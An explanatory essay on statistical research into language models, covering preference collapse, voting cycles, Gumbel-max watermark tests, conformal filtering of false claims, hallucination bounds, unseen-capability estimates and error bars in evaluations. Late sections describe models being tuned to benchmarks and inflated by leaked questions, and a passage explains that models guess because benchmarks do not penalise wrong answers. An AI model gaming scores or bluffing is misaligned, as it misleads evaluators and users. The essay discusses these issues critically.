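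They also found that variety can help on problems that have a right answer. Their models solved more hard problems when allowed several attempts. If 60% of the solutions that raters prefer use one kind of geometry, a collapsed model will use it on every attempt, even on a problem that needs the other kind.

Later papers differ on how much the KL penalty contributes to collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward itself. These findings are compatible with the formula above. Without a penalty, an option with only a 51% majority is chosen every time, so some penalty is better than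 none. But at the usual values of $\beta$ the penalty is too weak to preserve a split, and raising $\beta$ also strengthens the influence of the reference model.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), preference training tends to shrink diversity, but some models give answers that are more varied than their target, depending on the model and the dataset. An entropy bonus would make those models worse, so a developer has to measure whether a model's answers are too uniform or too varied before correcting the problem.

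Academic researchers have taken up the idea of preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which sets out a common theory of preference training, includes it as a theorem and credits Xiao and colleagues. Such citations are not evidence that any AI company has changed how it trains its models.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Preference matching assumes that scores can represent what people want. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), again including Su, studied when this assumption fails. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores fits these majorities, because A would need a higher score than B, B than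 C, and C than A.

This is Condorcet's paradox, long known to voting theorists. Liu and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. The result covers any scoring method, including Bradley–Terry.

They also asked how common cycles are. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 if each person draws a ranking at random from certain standard models. The "impossibility" in the title depends on those models. No cycle can arise if people disagree only about how long an answer should be and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. One cycle among thousands of possible answers may also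 do little harm if it involves only answers the LLM would rarely give.

Google DeepMind had already proposed a method that needs no scores, called Nash learning from human feedback, in which two LLMs compete to write the answer that people would prefer. In the example with three answers, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that, when the penalty for departing from the reference model is negligible, the method mixes its answers if and only if no single answer beats every other by majority. Under their random-ranking models, an answer that beats every other becomes rare as the number of answers grows. The proof extends an old result in voting theory to rankings that aren't all equally likely, which is a small example of the benefit to other fields that Su hopes for.

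Nash learning doesn't solve the drinks problem, though. Coffee beats tea, so the LLM would suggest coffee every time. Preference matching keeps the 70/30 split but needs scores. Nash learning can handle cycles, but when one answer beats all the rest, even by a bare majority, the model always gives that answer. The theorems make this choice clear, but developers still have to decide what a model should do when people disagree.

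### A signal hidden in the randomness

Watermarking is a better-defined problem for statistical theory. A company wants to recognize its own model's text without making that text worse or often mistaking human writing for the model's. The scheme Su's group has studied most is the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed while working with OpenAI.

At each step, a program combines the preceding tokens with a secret key to compute a number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but a key holder can compute them again. If the LLM gives token $w$ probability $P_w$, the program picks the token with the largest value of

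$$\frac{\ln U_w}{P_w}$$

Averaged over the random numbers, this rule picks each token with exactly the probability $P_w$ that the LLM assigned it, so the watermark does not change the next-token distribution.

To check a text, the key holder recomputes the numbers and notes the value $Y$ for each token. A person who doesn't know the key can't favour tokens with high numbers, so for human text $Y$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and averages one half. For watermarked text, $Y$ tends to be higher. When the LLM gives two tokens a probability of one half each, the program picks the one with the larger number, so $Y$ is below $y$ with probability $y^2$ and averages two thirds. When the LLM gives one token a probability of 1, the program must pick it, so $Y$ behaves as it does in human text and gives no signal.

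Detection is a standard hypothesis test. Suppose the key holder adds up the values of $Y$ over a text of 100 tokens. For human text the total is around 50, and a cutoff of 54.7 wrongly flags only about 5% of texts. If every token was a choice between two equal options, the total for watermarked text is around 67, and the test almost always detects it. Predictable text is hard to watermark detectably, whichever test is used. If only ten tokens were such choices and the rest were certain, the total is around 52, and the test detects the watermark only about one time in seven.

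Li, Ruan and colleagues, including Su, developed a common framework for such tests in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), which *The Annals of Statistics* published in 2025. The test needs only the text and the key, because $Y$ has the same distribution for human text whatever the LLM's probabilities would have been. The key holder can therefore set the rate of false accusations without knowing the prompt or running the model. This supports Su's view that statisticians can do useful work on an LLM while ignoring its inner workings.

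### Finding the best test

Instead of adding up $Y$, Aaronson had proposed adding up $-\ln(1-Y)$, which gives extra weight to values close to 1, and other researchers had proposed adding up $\ln Y$. Nobody had shown which was best. This is hard to tell because the answer depends on the LLM's probabilities, which change with every token and which the key holder doesn't know.

Li and colleagues handled this by planning for the worst case. They assumed that the most probable token never has a probability above $1-\Delta$, and looked for the score whose rate of missed watermarks falls fastest with the length of the text, even for the least helpful probabilities that the assumption allows. For $\Delta$ below one half, the hardest case is an LLM that gives one token probability $1-\Delta$ and another token $\Delta$. The best score is

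$$h(Y) = \ln\!\left(Y^{\Delta/(1-\Delta)} + Y^{(1-\Delta)/\Delta}\right)$$

This compares how likely a value of $Y$ is in that hardest case with how likely it is in human text.

They also compared the older rules and found that Aaronson's is better than $\ln Y$ when $\Delta$ is between 0.001 and about 0.178, and worse above that. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its top token a probability above 0.82, the range that favours Aaronson's rule, in 57% of about 5,000 token choices. They thus improved on his rule and explained why it had worked well, without finding a serious fault in it.

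In simulations and in tests on two open models, false alarms mostly stayed between 4% and 6% against a target of 5%, and the new rule missed less watermarked text than the older ones. A school would need a much stricter target, since at 5% it would wrongly accuse about 50 of every 1,000 honest students. The guarantee on false alarms depends on fresh random numbers at every step. Practical versions compute these numbers from only the last few tokens, so a repeated phrase produces the same numbers, and actual false alarms can exceed the theoretical rate. Li and colleagues point this out, but their theory doesn't address it. Choosing $\Delta$ also takes some knowledge of the model, because if the model might be certain of every token, no test has any guaranteed power.

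### Edited text and practical use

People often revise what an LLM writes, and an edited token no longer carries the watermark signal. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, using 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B and holding the false alarm rate to 1%. Editing 5% of the tokens cut the detection rate of an existing test from 87.8% to 64.7%.

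They treated an edited text as a mixture of tokens that carry the signal and tokens that don't, and asked when any test could distinguish such a mixture from human writing. In their model, both the share of marked tokens and the LLM's uncertainty shrink as the text gets longer. They found a boundary beyond which every test fails. Tests that add up scores, including their own earlier one, fail well before that boundary. Their new test compares the whole distribution of $Y$ with the one expected for human text. It works up to the boundary and doesn't require knowing how much the text was edited or what the LLM's probabilities were.

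This is the clearest case of theory finding something that trial and error had missed. Engineers could see that editing weakened detection, but they couldn't determine from experiments alone whether the watermark or the test was at fault. The proof shows that part of the loss came from the usual practice of adding up scores. But it concerns very long texts and doesn't guarantee that a heavily rewritten essay will remain detectable.

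A positive watermark test is strong evidence that the text came from the watermarked model, but a negative one doesn't show that a person wrote it, since the writer may have used a different model. Only someone with the key can run the test.

Li and colleagues report that OpenAI implemented the Gumbel-max watermark internally, though that doesn't mean the company marks the text its customers receive. OpenAI had the scheme before Su's group analysed it, which fits Recht's claim that theory follows practice. But a company that already uses this watermark could adopt the better tests without changing how its model generates text, and apply them to text it has already marked.

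## Whether statistics improves the measurement of language models

A watermark test can show where a text came from, but not whether it is true. Su recommends conformal prediction to limit false statements. It uses held-out examples to give guarantees on error rates without modelling the system.

### A guarantee from 99 examples

Suppose an LLM has answered 99 questions, people have marked every claim in the answers as true or false, and an automatic method has given each claim a confidence score. A filter will keep only the claims that score above a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, a statistician finds the lowest one that removes all the false claims from each answer, then sorts these 99 cutoffs from smallest to largest. For a 10% error target, the filter uses the 90th smallest on every new answer. With $n$ examples and an error target of $\alpha$, it uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$th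 smallest.

A new question has its own unknown cutoff. If the new question is like the old ones, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen cutoff, in which case the filter removes every false claim. This holds for any LLM and any quality of confidence scores, but poor scores lead to a high cutoff, which removes many true claims as well.

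Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this idea to GPT-4. They split each answer into separate claims and scored each claim mainly by how often it recurred in five more answers to the same question. They checked the claims by hand for 50 questions from each of three datasets. In short biographies, filtering out low-scoring claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from under a third to about 80%, but removed about half the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about a tenth of the steps.

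### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over questions. A filter that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 99% of the time about celebrities and much less often about obscure people. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this unevenness in biographies when they grouped people by views of their Wikipedia pages. Their method meets the target within each group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Someone has to choose the groups in advance, because a useful guarantee for every question is impossible without strong assumptions.

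They also tried to keep more of the text. On medical questions with a 90% target, a better combination of confidence scores raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Another method lets the promised accuracy vary so that most of the answer can be kept. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. A patient may not want either a nearly empty answer or one with only a 63% guarantee. In these experiments, a claim counted as true if an LLM judged that a reference answer supported it, and LLMs had written some of the reference answers.

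The other condition is that new questions and answers resemble the old ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke this condition by setting the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from smaller models. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the held-out examples restored the target rate, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

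An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore propose also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many still contain enough information to answer the question. Conformal prediction suits a hospital that uses one fixed model for a steady stream of similar questions. The hospital would need new marked examples after every model update and would have to notice when the questions changed.

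### Why models make up facts

Filtering removes false claims after an LLM has written them. In 2024 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala asked whether a model trained to predict text could avoid writing them. Their answer uses an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised as wartime codebreakers. In a random sample, the share of observations whose kind appears only once estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

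Consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a fact that appears there only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new to the model. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the source, must then give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell a person's true birthday from the hundreds of possible false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Leaving out small correction terms, the bound is

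$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\text{facts seen once}}{\text{all observations}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

As Su notes, the bound doesn't depend on the model's architecture or the quality of its data, so training on error-free text wouldn't remove it. But some systems can avoid hallucination. A database that returns only stored birthdays, and otherwise gives no answer, never produces a made-up one. The bound doesn't apply to it because it isn't a calibrated model of text.

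In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extended the theory to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They showed that a model's rate of false answers is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid, again with correction terms. They also partly blamed benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. If a benchmark deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would earn $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%.

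Su finds the work insightful but calls its probabilistic models "highly stylized" compared with hallucinations in practice. He suggests modelling facts and prompts in sequence to bring the theory closer to what LLMs do. The criticism is fair. LLMs also misread documents, make mistakes in reasoning and get facts wrong even when those facts appear many times in their training text. The share of facts that appear only once accounts for none of these errors. The criticism applies less to the scoring argument, because that argument needs no model of how facts arise.

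### Counting what a model has not yet shown

The same statistical idea can be applied to what an LLM writes. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues, including Su, tried to estimate how many theorems and diseases a model knows, including those it hasn't yet named. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 theorems and 3,000 times to list 50 diseases. They checked the names against reference sources such as Wikipedia and a standard catalogue of diseases, and merged different names for the same item.

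They then counted how many items each model had named once, twice, three times and so on. If $n_s$ is the number of items named exactly $s$ times, the expected number of new items in a second, equally large set of lists is

$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4 + \cdots$$

Items named only once were almost missed, so a large number of them suggests that many others narrowly failed to appear. To estimate how many new items would appear in 100 times as many additional lists, the researchers used a version of the formula that damps the later terms, which would otherwise grow out of control.

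| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
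| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Some rankings change when the models are ranked by their estimated totals. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, and DeepSeek-V3 overtakes Gemini 1.5 Flash on diseases. The larger Llama model ranks first on every count. Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs typically output 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but for theorems only one of the nine models, Qwen2.5-7B at 38%, falls in that range. For seven of the others, the share is between 59% and 84%.

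The long extrapolation is the weakest part of the method. The researchers tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was never more than three times the size of the rest, while the published estimates extrapolate by a factor of 100.

A further experiment shows how much the settings can affect the estimates. The models answered 340 biomedical questions, and the researchers counted the medical subject headings linked to the questions each model got right. GPT-4o covered 2,351 headings and Gemini 2,222, but their estimated totals were 19,965 and 14,898. Most of that gap comes from the number of terms kept in the formula, eight for GPT-4o and six for Gemini. If every heading had appeared exactly once, eight terms would multiply any model's count by about 8.7, and six terms by about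 6.8. The actual multipliers were 8.5 and 6.7.

The lists also probably do not measure knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost certainly knows more than 201 theorems, and more theorems than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It named few because it kept repeating the same ones. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes generation more random, increased both the observed and the estimated counts. The estimates therefore describe how varied a model's lists would become if someone kept asking. That is useful for studying the loss of diversity after preference training, but asking about each theorem directly would test knowledge better.

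Other evidence supports the premise that LLMs contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that when a model's answer is wrong or expresses uncertainty, the correct answer is often among the more probable candidates in its next-token distribution.

### What an error bar adds

Most evaluation is simpler than this: a developer gives a model a set of questions and reports the percentage it gets right. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic set out standard formulas for the uncertainty in such scores. He treated the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the test could have used. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error is

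$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that gets 12 of 15 questions right scores 80%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/15}$, or about 10 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 60% to just over 100%. The upper end is impossible because the formula needs many more questions, as Miller states. Wilson's interval, which is designed for small samples, gives about 55% to 93%. Another model that got 10 or 14 right might be equally good.

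When test questions are related, a score is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several of them. Accounting for this tripled the standard error for the Anthropic models that Miller examined.

Statistics can also help detect a difference between two models that is unclear from their separate error bars. Suppose that on the same 1,000 questions, model A scores 82% and model B scores 80%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. But suppose only A is right on 40 questions and only B is right on 20. Comparing the models question by question then reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points without any more tests, and the gap is unlikely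 to be chance.

### The dispute over the NeurIPS checklist

On 3 July 2025, Recht objected to the growth of statistical advice in the author checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2021 the checklist had one line on error bars. By 2024 the organisers wanted authors to state what their error bars captured, how they had calculated them and what assumptions they had made. Recht counted 3,800 words in the whole checklist, about twice the original length. The organisers had called it experimental but had no control group, and he said nobody had explained why, or whether, the statistical rules improved the papers. Authors could still withhold their code, although they had to explain their normal approximations.

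He thought error bars especially pointless on a test such as AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems. It is interesting if a machine can solve even one, and with so few problems a researcher can just read the answers. He conceded that the 2021 question was reasonable, because much of machine learning uses randomized algorithms and it is worth checking whether a result is stable across runs.

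Recht is right about claims that a model can do something. One correct solution to a hard problem proves that the model can solve it, and reading the solution can reveal a lucky guess or a copied argument, which a percentage can't. But developers also use such tests to claim that one model is better than another. If one model leads by two problems out of 15, the standard error shows that the lead may well disappear on another 15, and reading the answers doesn't show this.

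Jessica Hullman replied to a similar objection from a commenter on her post. She saw the problem as authors comparing a new method with others in a few settings and then writing as if it should replace them all. She granted that machine learning has an advantage over social science because other researchers are likely to rerun the code and expose selective results. She doubted that significance tests were the answer and worried about false rigour. But she didn't see why any of this should excuse authors from reporting uncertainty or saying what their error bars represent. She justifies clearer reporting but gives no evidence that a compulsory checklist produces it, which was Recht's complaint.

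### Errors that more questions don't remove

The same commenter gave an example of the systematic errors that Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, considers more important than sampling errors. He tried several models near the top of a coding leaderboard, and their ranking didn't match his experience because his prompts, tools and programming languages differed from the leaderboard's. More questions of the same kind would have narrowed the error bars without making the test more like his work.

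Leaked questions have a similar effect. Suppose a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorized the answers to a tenth of a 10,000-question test. It will score about 73%, with a standard error of less than half a point. The narrow error bar makes this score look reliable even though it excludes the true figure of 70%.

Su also worries about inflated scores. He describes an "evaluation crisis" in which developers optimize models for particular benchmarks, and compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a model, whose scores on a 500-question test vary independently around 80%. If it reports only the best score, that score will be about 83% on average, and an ordinary error bar won't account for its having been chosen as the highest of 20.

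Recht considers the harm from p-hacking wildly overstated, and he has evidence from image recognition. In 2019 he and three co-authors built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one, so years of competition had not spoiled the ranking. The fall also supports the point about systematic error, since the standard error on the 10,000 new images was under half a point, too small to explain it. LLM benchmarks are more vulnerable, however, because their questions can end up in the training text.

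One defence against leaked questions is to keep writing new ones, but this brings sampling error back. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a mathematics benchmark that regularly adds new problems. Qwen3.5-397B scored 23.1% on the December 2025 problems and 47.8% on the January 2026 problems. If there were about 25 problems a month, each score would have a standard error of about 10 points, and chance could explain much of the jump. The January problems may also have been easier. Evaluators who replace questions to avoid leaks therefore need error bars more than those who reuse a large fixed test.

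### How evaluators report uncertainty in 2026

Error bars have become more common, but many are hard to interpret. In the post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, found that AI companies often publish scores without error bars. When they do include them, they nearly always show one standard error each way. Such a range captures the true value only about 68% of the time, although readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Google DeepMind used standard errors for a mathematics system, and the data company Scale AI showed ranges without saying what they represented. The only report Arawjo found with 95% intervals came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Academic practice is no better by one measure he cites, since only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks included any statistical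 test.

Anthropic's label for the error bars on some recent results, "bootstrap sampling within problems", shows why the definition matters. Arawjo points out that readers can't tell from the label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Judging by the wording, Anthropic appears to have resampled a model's repeated answers to the same problems. Error bars made that way show how much a score changes between runs, which is the check Recht accepts. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which readers need to know to judge how the model would do on new ones.

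Government evaluators have had basic statistical tools since at least 2024. By then Inspect, the free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, had a function for the standard error, and Miller found that it used the correct formula. Such a function does the arithmetic, but the evaluator still has to decide which questions represent the intended use and whether the model has seen them before.
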